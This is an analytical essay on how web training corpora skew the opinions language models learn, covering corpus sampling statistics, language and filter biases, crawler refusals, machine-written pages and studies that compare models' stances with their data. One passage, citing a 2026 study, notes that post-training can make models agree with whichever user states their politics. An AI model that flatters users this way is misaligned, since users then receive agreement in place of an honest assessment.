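Pretraining counts tokens, so to adapt the identity, replace R with T, the number of tokens each person has written on the question in the corpus. For most people T is 0. The token-weighted mean is the sum of T × G divided by the sum of T, and the same steps as before give

token-weighted mean − population mean = Cov(T, G) / mean(T) = ρ(T, G) × CV(T) × σ.

Here ρ(T, G) is the correlation between how much people write and what they think. CV(T), the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of T divided by its mean, both calculated over the whole population, including people who write nothing. Meng gives an equivalent formula for polls that weight their respondents. In a corpus, the number of tokens each person wrote acts as their weight, although nobody chose these weights to make the estimate more accurate.

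If T is always 0 or 1, its mean is f and its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). CV(T) is then √((1−f)/f), and the formula becomes Meng's original. The result is the same if every writer produces 500 tokens, because the 500 cancels.

The village bypass from the previous section provides a check. Ten supporters wrote 5,000 words each and 90 opponents wrote 50 each. The mean of T is 545 and its standard deviation is 1,485, so CV(T) is about 2.72. σ is 0.3, and ρ is 1 because the amount written depends entirely on the writer's side. The product of the three is 0.82, which is the gap between the supporters' share of the villagers (10 percent) and their share of the words (92 percent). All 100 villagers wrote something, so the whole error comes from differences in how much they wrote.

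In a larger hypothetical example, a country is evenly split on some question, so σ is 0.5. Five percent of adults write about it, all in equal amounts, and ρ is 0.01. About 5.2 percent of supporters write, compared with 4.8 percent of opponents. CV(T) is √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.4, and the corpus overstates support by 2.2 points. If the country has 200 million adults, its 10 million writers provide an estimate of support only as accurate as one from a random sample of 526 adults.

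If the amount of text instead varies among the writers with a coefficient of variation of 3, roughly as it would if one writer in ten produced nearly all of it, CV(T) for the whole population becomes √((1 − 0.05 + 3²)/0.05), or about 14.1. If ρ stays at 0.01, the error rises to about 7 points, and the corpus is only as accurate as a random sample of 50 people.

| Hypothetical corpus, 5% of adults writing | CV(T) | ρ(T, G) | Error | Effective sample size |
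|---|---|---|---|---|
| All writers write the same amount | 4.4 | 0.01 | 2.2 points | 526 |
| Amounts vary, ρ stays the same | 14.1 | 0.01 | 7.1 points | 50 |
| Amounts vary, unrelated to writers' opinions | 14.1 | 0.003 | 2.2 points | 526 |

However, ρ need not stay the same. If heavy and light writers hold the same opinions on average, the token-weighted mean equals the ordinary average among writers. The error then remains 2.2 points, and ρ falls to about 0.003, exactly offsetting the rise in CV(T). For ρ to stay at 0.01, heavy writers must lean further towards one side than other writers. If they lean the other way, they can cancel the original error or reverse it. So unequal writing does not add error by itself, but it gives the opinions of a few people great influence over the result.

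A larger crawl doesn't necessarily reduce the error. If it doubles the text from every writer, ρ, CV(T) and σ all stay the same, so the error does too. Adding new writers can reduce the error, but slowly. In the equal-amounts case, if the share of adults who write doubled to 10 percent and ρ stayed at 0.01, the error would fall only from 2.2 points to 1.5.

The formula describes the text, not the model trained on it, but there is some evidence that models do pick up token counts. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and counted mentions of well-known and obscure subjects in 7.4 trillion tokens. The models' judgments of which subjects were popular followed these counts more closely than popularity on Wikipedia, especially in the larger models. This result concerns judgments of popularity,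 so it doesn't show that models' opinions on issues such as immigration also follow token counts.

### Limits of the identity

A corpus's ρ can differ from one question to another. In the 2016 survey that Meng analyzed, ρ was about −0.005 for Trump support but close to zero for Hillary Clinton support, even though the same people answered both questions. A corpus could similarly match a country's opinions on taxes but be far off on religion. A developer who finds that a corpus matches a poll on one subject has learned little about the others.

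No one can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because it depends on how the people in the sample differ from those outside it. Meng could calculate it only because the election revealed the true result. For web text, a developer would need a good poll of the target population on the same question, and that poll would already supply the number the developer wanted. Meng suggests borrowing a plausible range for ρ from similar cases, but researchers would first have to compare estimates from web text with poll results on many questions.

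The identity also assumes that the recorded opinions are sincere. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to have had the vaccine. If only half of them have, the estimate is 50 points too high, and putting that error into Meng's formula would give a large ρ even though there was no selection. Errors can also cancel out. If only vaccinated people respond and half of them misread the question, the survey correctly reports 50 percent, and its calculated ρ is zero. Sarcasm, quotation and advertising create the same problem in text. The formula doesn't cover writing by machines or by people outside the target population, because those tokens don't belong to anyone in the population.

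The paradox concerns estimates of a population's opinions, so it doesn't mean that developers are wrong to collect more text. They routinely plan training with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's performance will improve as its size and training data grow. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* tested such laws on more than 2,000 models.

Meng's σ helps explain why a skewed set of writers can still teach a model grammar. Nearly everyone who writes in English puts "the" before the noun, so σ is close to zero and the error is tiny whoever does the writing. But where dialects differ, the model will tend to learn the usage of those who write most. Facts are different because the correct answer isn't an average of what people believe. A model can learn the boiling point of ethanol from a few thousand chemists, and more text makes it more likely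 that the corpus includes them.

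## Who writes web text, and what crawling and filtering keep

Researchers can't calculate a web corpus's data defect correlation from the corpus alone, but they can identify the stages at which people or their writing are left out. Some people have no internet connection. Most of those who have one publish little, crawlers miss much of what people publish, and filters discard a large part of what crawlers save.

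### Access

ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 (ITU, 2026). The other 2 billion have almost no way to put their own words on the web. The widest gap is by income, with 93 percent of people online in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. In cities, 82 percent of people are online, compared with 63 percent in the countryside. The figures are 79 percent for men and 74 percent for women, and 86 percent for people aged 15 to 24 and 74 percent for everyone else.

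Lack of a signal explains little of why people are offline. About 97 percent of people are within range of at least a 3G mobile network, so at least seven in eight of those offline could connect if they had a device, the money and the skills. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 percent of average income, compared with 1.2 percent worldwide.

The coverage error that results depends on two things:

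error = share of the population missing × (average among those covered − average among those missing).

Suppose 60 percent of internet users support some policy, but only 40 percent of people who are offline do. With 24 percent of the world offline, a perfect poll of internet users would overstate world support by 0.24 × 20, or about 5 points. In low-income countries, where 68 percent of people are offline, the same 20-point gap would produce an error of nearly 14 points. Corpora also contain text from earlier years, when fewer people were online.

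### Languages

The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes the archive of web pages that many training corpora start from. Its September 2026 crawl holds 2.17 billion pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that 40.6 percent of pages in the July crawl were mainly in English.

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in 30 languages, lists each language's number of speakers and its share of pages in the March 2026 crawl. The last column here is that share divided by the number of speakers, scaled so that English equals 1.

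| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 4.2 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% | 1.7 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 1.6 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 1 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.3 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 0.2 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.17 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.02 |

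Czech has about 200 times as many web pages per speaker as Tamil. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset for Indian languages, reports that Hindi makes up about 0.2 percent of Common Crawl and all Indian languages together about 1 percent. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) compared each language's share of pages with its share of the world's speakers. English had 42.1 percent of the pages and 18.5 percent of the speakers, while Arabic had 0.7 percent of the pages and 4.1 percent of the speakers.

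These ratios exaggerate the absence of some people. The program that identifies languages probably undercounts languages written in non-Latin scripts, and the speaker numbers include second languages, so many people appear in several rows. Someone who speaks Tamil at home may write online in English. *M-GATE* gives the example of the Philippines, where Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but most of the web is in English. Filipinos' opinions therefore appear in the corpus more often than the Tagalog share suggests, but the additional opinions come from people comfortable writing in English, who may think differently from those who aren't.

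The crawl's language shares also differ from those of the web as a whole. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) that English accounts for 20 percent of all web pages, Chinese for 19 percent and Hindi for 3.8 percent. If these estimates are right, Chinese has only about a quarter of the share in Common Crawl that it has on the web, and Hindi about a twentieth. Chinese and Indian writers would then be missing mainly because crawlers don't reach their pages, which a developer could fix, and less because they write little. But OBDILCI calculated several of its figures from other estimates. A third source, W3Techs, finds English on about half of all websites whose language it can identify. The three sources put the share of English at 20, 41 and 50 percent, but they don't all count the same thing.

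In OBDILCI's figures for the million most visited sites, the Chinese share falls to 2.8 percent and Hindi's to 0.75 percent. OBDILCI attributes the drop partly to the traffic rankings, whose sources favour European languages. A developer who used such a ranking to choose "important" sites would import that skew.

In a small language, a few publishers can supply much of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, comes from state media. The share was 17.8 percent for Uyghur, 8.3 percent for Turkmen and 7.8 percent for Belarusian, mostly from outlets that the paper classes as state-controlled. It was 5.3 percent for Arabic and 0.2 percent for Chinese, which has so much other text in the corpus. According to the paper, the crawl's coverage and filtering may account for some of these differences. Adding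 more Uyghur text from the same sources would raise the language's share of the corpus but could leave Uyghur speakers' own opinions as scarce as before.

### A frame that moves

Common Crawl also sorts its pages by the ending of their web address, counting .fr, for example, as European. In 2026, 29.7 percent of pages have European endings, 8.9 percent Asian, 3.0 percent South American and 0.6 percent African. Another 45 percent end in .com or .net, which sites in any country can use. Most American sites use such addresses, so these figures are a poor measure of the United States' share.

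They do show how much the crawl can change from year to year. British addresses made up 1.75 percent of pages in 2022, 0.77 percent in 2023 and 2.09 percent in 2024. The Brazilian and Australian shares also fell by about half in 2023 and more than doubled the next year. The amount of British writing online did not change that much in a year, so most of the change must come from which pages the crawler visited. In an earlier and larger shift, addresses with European endings fell from 22.8 percent of pages in 2012 to 6.0 percent in 2013. Anyone using successive crawls to measure changes in opinion first has to rule out changes in the crawl.

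Skrenta (2026) wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl's dataset "should be representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. The open web is a population of pages, so a crawl could meet this target perfectly and still leave out everyone who is offline or writes nothing online. Common Crawl has also asked speakers of languages other than English to send in addresses of sites they know, which its crawler then visits, much as a pollster recruits from an underrepresented group. This should find more text, but the volunteers decide which parts of their own community the crawler reaches.

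### The people who post

Not everyone with internet access writes web text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates for the claim that an active minority of users produces most web content and that Western, educated and rich populations are overrepresented in that minority. In *Bias on the Web* (2018), Baeza-Yates reported that about 2,000 people, or 0.04 percent of registered editors, had posted the first versions of half of English Wikipedia's articles.

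Posting on social media is also concentrated among a small share of users. The Pew Research Center found in *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) that among American adults on Twitter, the most active tenth wrote 80 percent of the tweets. These users were more likely than the rest to be women and to tweet about politics.

Concentration of this kind makes an estimate less precise even when it doesn't cause bias. A standard approximation in survey statistics treats n respondents with unequal weights as equivalent to n/(1 + CV²) respondents with equal weights. CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, here the number of tweets each person wrote. If a tenth of users write 80 percent of the tweets, and activity is equal within each of the two groups, CV² is about 5.4. A random sample of 1,000 users, counted by tweet, would then be about as accurate as 155 users counted once each. This assumes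 that heavy and light users hold the same opinions on average. If they don't, counting by tweet also biases the estimate.

Reddit and Wikipedia matter more than their size suggests, because developers use them to decide which other pages are good. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) cited a 2016 Pew survey in which 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29, and other surveys in which 8.8 to 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Reddit's users have changed since 2016, but much of what they wrote then is still available.

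### Ten million sites and their owners

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied who produces English web text, using pages where site owners describe themselves. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for English-language sites with an address containing a word such as "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They found 10.3 million sites and paired each self-description with one other random page from the same site.

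About three quarters of the sites, 7.7 million, belonged to organisations. The researchers classed a site as an organisation's if the page address contained "about-us", and as an individual's if it contained "about-me" or "bio". Many addresses contained only "about", so the researchers trained a classifier to sort these sites by the pronouns and the number of people's names on the page. In tests, the classifier scored 89 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

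The large share of organisations makes web text harder to compare with a poll, which would interview a plumber but not also the plumbing firm. A company's website may express views about work, money or the environment, but those are the views the company wants customers to read.

For the 2.6 million individuals, the researchers looked for social roles. They labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and used them to train a language model to pick out phrases in which people say what they are, such as a designer or a mother. It found at least one role on 78 percent of individuals' pages. They then matched the roles to an American classification of occupations:

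| Occupation family | Sites |
|---|---|
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1.1 million |
| Production | 620,000 |
| Community and social service | 452,000 |
| Computing and mathematics | 365,000 |
| Education and libraries | 308,000 |

More than half of the individuals with an identified role therefore had one in the arts or media. The families of roles overlap, because pages that listed any role listed 5.5 on average and a word like "designer" fits several families. This overlap probably explains why production, which one would expect to mean factory work, comes second. The overall tilt toward arts and media still makes sense, because photographers and writers need a website to find clients, unlike warehouse workers and bus drivers.

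A program matched sites to countries using the place names on their pages. It found a country for 63 percent of sites, while a method that uses only the endings of web addresses found one for 10 percent. In a hand check of 200 pages, about 79 percent of the sites with a country came from the one their page mentioned most often. The United States had 3.0 million of the 6.5 million sites matched to a country, or 46 percent. Britain had 803,000, India 335,000, Canada 306,000 and Australia 269,000. Nigeria, where English is an official language, had 30,000 sites for more than 200 million people, while New Zealand had 78,000 for about 5 million.

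*AboutMe* is the most detailed description available of who is behind English web text, but it describes sites, not individual writers, and only sites with an "about" page. A forum with a million members has at most one self-description, written by its owner. People who write "about" pages may also differ from those who don't. The researchers chose not to infer race or gender, which people seldom state on these pages and which a program could easily get wrong.

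### What ten filters keep

Lucy and colleagues then ran the paired pages through ten filters that developers had used. Four score how likely a page is to be in English. Another, from DeepMind's model Gopher, is a set of fixed rules. For example, it rejects pages that have fewer than 50 words, too much repetition, or fewer than two of eight very common English words.

The other five score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection that someone has judged to be good. In most of them, the developer trains a classifier to distinguish about 300 million tokens of the reference collection from about as many tokens of ordinary Common Crawl pages. The developer then scores new pages with the classifier and keeps those most like the reference. One of the five instead measures how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page's words.

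The researchers applied each classifier strictly, keeping only the top tenth of pages, and leniently, removing only the bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to who wrote a page or what it was about, 10 percent of each group's pages would be kept under the strict version and 10 percent removed under the lenient one. The actual results depended heavily on the reference collection.

| Reference collection | Kept most often by the strict version | Removed most often by the lenient version |
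|---|---|---|
| Pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up | Game developers 43%, news sites 32% | Home inspectors 31%, estate agents 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, news sites 28% | Quilters 25%, personal blogs 21% |
| Wikipedia itself | Sopranos 33%, research sites 26% | Cleaning and repair firms 22%, wedding planners 21% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books together | Correspondents 38%, news sites 27% | Home inspectors 33%, estate agents 24% |

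These "quality" filters therefore select pages partly by subject. News sites made up 1.4 percent of the pages before the strict Reddit-based filter and 4.5 percent after it, so the share of journalists' writing roughly tripled. This could shift the corpus's opinions on any question where journalists differ from other people. The filter may also select for belief more directly. It kept about 325 of roughly 1,050 pages by self-described atheists, or 31 percent, three times the average rate.

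The Gopher rules do not use a reference collection, but they still remove a larger share of pages on some subjects than on others. They removed 47 percent of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent from sites about law. Among roles, jewellery designers lost 42 percent of their pages and counsellors 16 percent. Many of the removed pages were short, and the researchers found that a sample included product lists whose original pages had probably relied on pictures. Losing these lists may be little loss to readers, but the same rules also reduce the presence of people who work in visual trades.

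Regional differences were smaller. The Gopher rules removed 26 percent of pages from Northern Europe, 30 percent from Southern Asia and 31 percent from Eastern Asia. This reduced Eastern Asia's presence relative to Northern Europe's by about 7 percent, which is far less than the differences in pages per speaker. The language filters were harsher, and one of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were entirely in English but contained many names that the program misclassified as foreign words. Asian pages still scored lowest for English after the researchers controlled for subject and length.

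Every filter favoured individuals over organisations, though the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for editing. Gopher, for example, removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored higher on all five reference-based filters, but the correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.23. A country's wealth made no clear difference once the researchers excluded China, whose total wealth was very high and whose pages were heavily filtered.

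The site characteristics the study measured (subject, region, type of owner and length) together explained only 8 to 12 percent of the variation in scores from three of the quality classifiers. Whether a page is kept therefore depends mostly on other features of its text. Nobody has measured whether those features are related to opinions.

### School newspapers and newer filters

When writers cover different subjects, it is hard to tell whether a filter favors the writer or the subject. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) reduced this problem by comparing articles from American high school newspapers, whose writers are close in age and cover similar events. The study scored the articles with a copy of the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The scores also didn't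 match other measures of quality, such as whether a news source is factually reliable or a book has won prizes.

This is closer to the survey problem than anything in *AboutMe*. Teenagers in rich and poor districts are likely to differ in some of their opinions, and the filter would shift the mix of text towards richer districts even though no one examined those opinions.

Many newer filters replace the reference collection with a language model's judgment. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, developers had the language model Llama 3 grade pages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the grades. The developers of DCLM, another large corpus, kept a classifier trained on examples because models trained on the text it selected scored higher on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Choosing a filter this way makes sense if the goal is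 to raise test scores, but it doesn't measure whether the filter keeps text from a wide range of people.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Most were more likely to keep texts in mainstream white American English. Filters for harmful content can have a similar effect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cites several studies in which such filters disproportionately flagged text by or about minorities. When people from a minority describe being insulted, they may use the same words as the insult, and a filter that looks for those words will flag both.

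Stricter filtering doesn't always make a better model. Lucy and colleagues cite work by Leo Gao showing that discarding too much text with one quality classifier lowered performance on some tasks. So a developer might sometimes be able to keep text from more kinds of writers without making the model less capable.

### Weights that nobody chose for representation

In the token version of Meng's formula, T is the number of tokens that each person has written in the corpus. By the time training ends, what matters is how many tokens the model has seen from that person, which on average is

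T = tokens written × share crawled × share kept × number of repetitions.

The last three factors act as weights, but developers and crawl operators don't set them to match a population. Suppose shopkeepers and journalists each write 10 million words about a sales tax. The crawler reaches half of the shopkeepers' text and 80 percent of the journalists'. The filter keeps 10 percent of the shopkeepers' crawled text and 30 percent of the journalists', and the developer trains on the journalists' text twice. Counting the repeat, the training data then includes 4.8 million words from journalists and 500,000 from shopkeepers, a ratio of nearly ten to one.

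Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, but developers usually combine several, and their effects can compound. If five filters each independently reduced one region's presence relative to another's by 7 percent, the total reduction would be about 30 percent. It would be smaller if they all removed the same pages.

The proportions in which developers mix sources can have a larger effect than any filter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) reported that GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through the filtered Common Crawl text only 0.44 times, so a sentence from Wikipedia counted nearly eight times as much as one from Common Crawl. A collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22 percent of the training mix but only about 4 percent of the available tokens. Reddit users' votes thus worked as survey weights, mostly without the voters'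 knowledge.

Pages can also be repeated when collections overlap. The report on the open model *Apertus* (2025) describes a training mix that includes several English web collections, all made from Common Crawl. Two of these, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, were filtered with the same classifier for educational value, and they share some pages. The model can see a shared page twice, so pages the classifier rated highly may gain extra weight in addition to being kept.

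Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, has the opposite effect. Developers do it to save computing time and make a model less likely to memorise text. It also limits the influence of spammers and of any article that hundreds of sites reprint. But if 5,000 people post the same letter against a new airport, deduplication may leave only one copy, while 50 different articles by a single supporter all remain. A pollster would count all 5,000 identical answers. Deduplication makes a corpus more like a list of what people have said, with less information about how many people said each thing.

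### Sites that refuse crawlers

A site's owner can list banned crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl and most large developers say they comply. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the sites behind three public training corpora. They found that restrictions added in a single year had closed off about 5 percent of all tokens in C4, a filtered version of a 2019 crawl, and about 28 percent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, so many sites now block them without their owners having thought much about it.

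When a site blocks a crawler, that is a form of nonresponse. Analysts have an advantage over pollsters who use opt-in panels, because the refusals are public and analysts can look up which sites refused. However, the site's owner makes the decision for text that other people wrote. When Reddit blocked most crawlers in 2024, the decision covered every comment its users had ever posted, regardless of what those users wanted.

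Whether refusals shift the opinions in the remaining text depends on which sites refuse crawlers. News publishers such as the *New York Times* were among the early ones to refuse, because they sell their articles and have lawyers to protect them. A company selling garden furniture has reason to welcome crawlers, since they can publicize its products. Suppose that news sites supply 30 percent of the text about a new bridge, and that 60 percent of their text supports it, compared with 40 percent of the text elsewhere. Overall support in the corpus is then 46 percent. If half the news text disappears, support in the corpus falls to about 43.5 percent without any change in people's opinions.

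Refusals have had an uneven effect so far because they apply mainly to future crawls. A page saved in 2019 stays in the 2019 snapshot even if its publisher later opts out, so a developer who combines old and new crawls gets that publisher's old opinions beside everyone else's new ones. *Apertus* also removed text from earlier crawls when the publisher had since opted out. Some publishers that refuse crawlers are willing to sell access. Reddit has sold access to Google and OpenAI, so its users may be missing from public corpora but present in those of companies that can pay. Lucy and colleagues add that exclusion isn't always a loss to the people excluded, since some writers would rather not have their text used to train a model. A developer who respects that choice accepts some nonresponse error.

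### Pages that machines wrote

Opt-in panels attract bogus respondents, who invent answers or use software to fill in surveys for the payment. Machine-written pages create a similar problem in a corpus by taking up a share of the tokens.

Estimates of how much web text is machine-written measure different things. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl in 2025 and classified about half of the newest ones as machine-written, meaning that the detector attributed more than half of the article to a machine. Ahrefs, another marketing firm, checked 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found some machine-written text on 74 percent of them, but only 2.5 percent were entirely machine-written. Both estimates are more than a year old and apply only to new pages, which are a small part of a corpus that goes back many years.

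Detectors also make mistakes, which matter most when machine text is rare. If machines wrote 10 percent of a set of pages, a detector that missed 5 percent of those pages and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would flag 14 percent of the set.

A share of machine text, s, changes the average opinion in a corpus by

s × (average in machine text − average in human text).

If machines wrote half the text on some question, and 65 percent of their text favoured one side compared with 50 percent of people's, then 57.5 percent of all the text on that question would favour that side. The direction of the shift is hard to predict, because a machine-written page may reflect the view of the person who ordered it, the tendencies of the model that wrote it, or only an attempt to rank well in search results.

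Suppose instead that machines reproduce the opinions in their training text in the same proportions. If 40 percent of that older text supported a policy, and 60 percent of what people write now does, a corpus that is half machine-written will show 50 percent support, because the machine text pulls the average towards older opinion. The machine text also carries over any imbalance in who wrote the older corpus and whose writing passed its filters.

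Some developers add machine-written text on purpose. Wilson and colleagues note that about 40 percent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic, meaning that other models had generated them. Developers who do this know which text is synthetic and can count it separately. Nobody has a reliable list of the machine-written text on the web, and quality filters are unlikely to remove it because they were built to keep fluent, well-organised prose.

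## How opinions in the corpus reach the model

Pretraining text has few reliable labels for who wrote it, but it contains clues. People who write "undocumented migrants" tend to hold different views on immigration from people who write "illegal immigrants". A model that uses such clues predicts the rest of a document better, so training rewards it for learning which opinions go with which kinds of writing.

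### What a model learns from a mixed crowd

Suppose that every document in a corpus comes from one of several groups of writers. Each answer then follows a given prompt in the proportion

p(answer | prompt) = Σ P(group | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, group),

where the sum runs over the groups. The last term is how often a group's writers follow the prompt with that answer. P(group | prompt) is the chance that a text containing the prompt came from that group. It depends on the group's share of the tokens and on how typical the prompt is of its writing:

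P(group | prompt) ∝ token share × p(prompt | group).

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. A perfectly trained model's responses would therefore be distributed as if someone had guessed the writer's group and then answered as its members do.

Suppose group A supplies 80 percent of the tokens and supports some policy 70 percent of the time, while group B supplies 20 percent and supports it 30 percent of the time. If the prompt is equally typical of both groups' writing, the model gives support a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent. A prompt more typical of one group would move that figure toward the group's own rate of support. If each group is half the population, true support is 50 percent, so the 62 percent figure overstates it by 12 points.

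| Wording of the prompt | Chance that the writer is in A | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both groups | 80% | 62% |
| 50 times as common in A | 99.5% | 69.8% |
| 4 times as common in B | 50% | 50% |
| 50 times as common in B | 7% | 33% |

A group that wrote little of the text can thus have little influence on the answer to a neutral prompt, though a prompt in the group's own style still brings out its opinions. Such prompts don't bring out the opinions of people who have written nothing. Reweighting the text would change each group's share of the tokens and therefore the 62 percent figure.

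The formula describes an ideal case, because real models don't reach the lowest possible loss. A survey question may also appear nowhere in the corpus, in which case the model has to extrapolate from related text. The answers also depend on how people use the model. A program that always picks the most probable answer would express support every time, so 62 percent support would become 100 percent.

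Wording shifts the answers of current models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions on ten contentious topics. The questions in each pair differed only in loaded terms, such as the two for migrants above. The answers differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, toward the side the terms favored. Swapping the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2 percent for the three without.

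The mixture formula predicts a shift in this direction, but flattery would also produce one. Post-training can teach a model to agree with whoever is talking to it, and the same models moved towards the views of users who stated their politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that they can't tell from their study design which cause is at work.

### The political content of open corpora

Researchers can look for the token shares directly when developers publish their training data. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose public corpora barely overlap. They drew about 500,000 documents at random from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's main corpus, and about 200,000 from each of the other pretraining corpora, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. They also examined two of OLMo 3's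 post-training datasets, one of example answers and one of paired better and worse replies.

Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered both centrist text and text with no political content.

| Training data | Model | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
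| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | OLMo 3 base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (end of pretraining) | OLMo 3 base | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example answers (post-training) | OLMo 3 after this stage | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Paired replies (post-training) | OLMo 3 after this stage | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

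Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contain less political text, but what they contain is more one-sided.

The classifiers' errors affect these figures. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, the classifiers found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. If they missed documents at the same rates in Dolma 3, the ratio would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77.

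False alarms are a bigger worry, because well over 90 percent of each corpus is neutral. The classifiers gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral news articles. They must make this mistake much less often on recipes and product pages, since they flagged only 6 percent of Dolma 3. But the second test, on 145 documents from a training corpus, included no neutral ones, so it can't show how many of the flagged documents are political.

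As a check, the researchers counted how many of the flagged documents came from 94 well-known news outlets. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of these documents. This check adds little evidence, because 79 percent of the listed outlets (74 of 94) lean left.

Ceron and colleagues didn't compare the ratios with any population. A ratio of 2 therefore shows that the political text leans left, but not that it leans further left than the people the model is supposed to represent.

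### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

The last column of the table comes from a second analysis, which scored both the data and the models on eight policy issues, such as a larger welfare state and tighter limits on immigration. For the data, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy, and the score was

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

A classifier found 971 documents in the Pile that supported a larger welfare state and 447 that opposed it, a net score of 0.37 (the difference divided by the total). On 200 hand-labelled documents, about 78 percent of the stances the classifier reported were correct, and it found about 84 percent of those present. Its precision was lowest on law and order, at 69 percent.

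To test the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help people decide how to vote, such as the statement that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They gave the models 72 versions of each statement, including paraphrases and reversals, and collected 30 answers to each version. The correlation between the data's scores and the model's averaged 0.88 over seven comparisons. Pythia was the exception, and many of its answers were unusable.

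Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only eight issues. The 95 percent interval for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining corpora's scores also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average and at 0.997 for RefinedWeb and the Pile. Any model whose scores correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's must therefore correlate at between 0.84 and 0.91 with the Pile's. Falcon 2 matches the Pile about as well as it matches RefinedWeb, although the Pile wasn't in its training data, so the method is of little use for identifying which corpus shaped a model.

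It can't even show that a model follows its corpus from issue to issue. The left favours four of the eight policies and the right favours the other four, so any two sources that lean left will tend to score high on the first four and low on the rest. Based on the published document counts, the scores of a model that took the left's side on all eight issues with equal strength would correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb's, slightly more than Falcon 2's do.

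Correlation also ignores the size of the scores. A model whose scores were all half as large as its corpus's would still correlate perfectly with it. Representation depends on how many points a model's support for a policy moves when support in the corpus moves by ten, which a correlation doesn't measure. Ceron and colleagues call their results associative and say that changing the data might not change the model proportionally.

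### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with the opinions of the public and those in corpora, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had said in an existing survey whether they agreed with the Court. The researchers asked eight models the same questions, using six prompt formats and collecting 30 answers per case.

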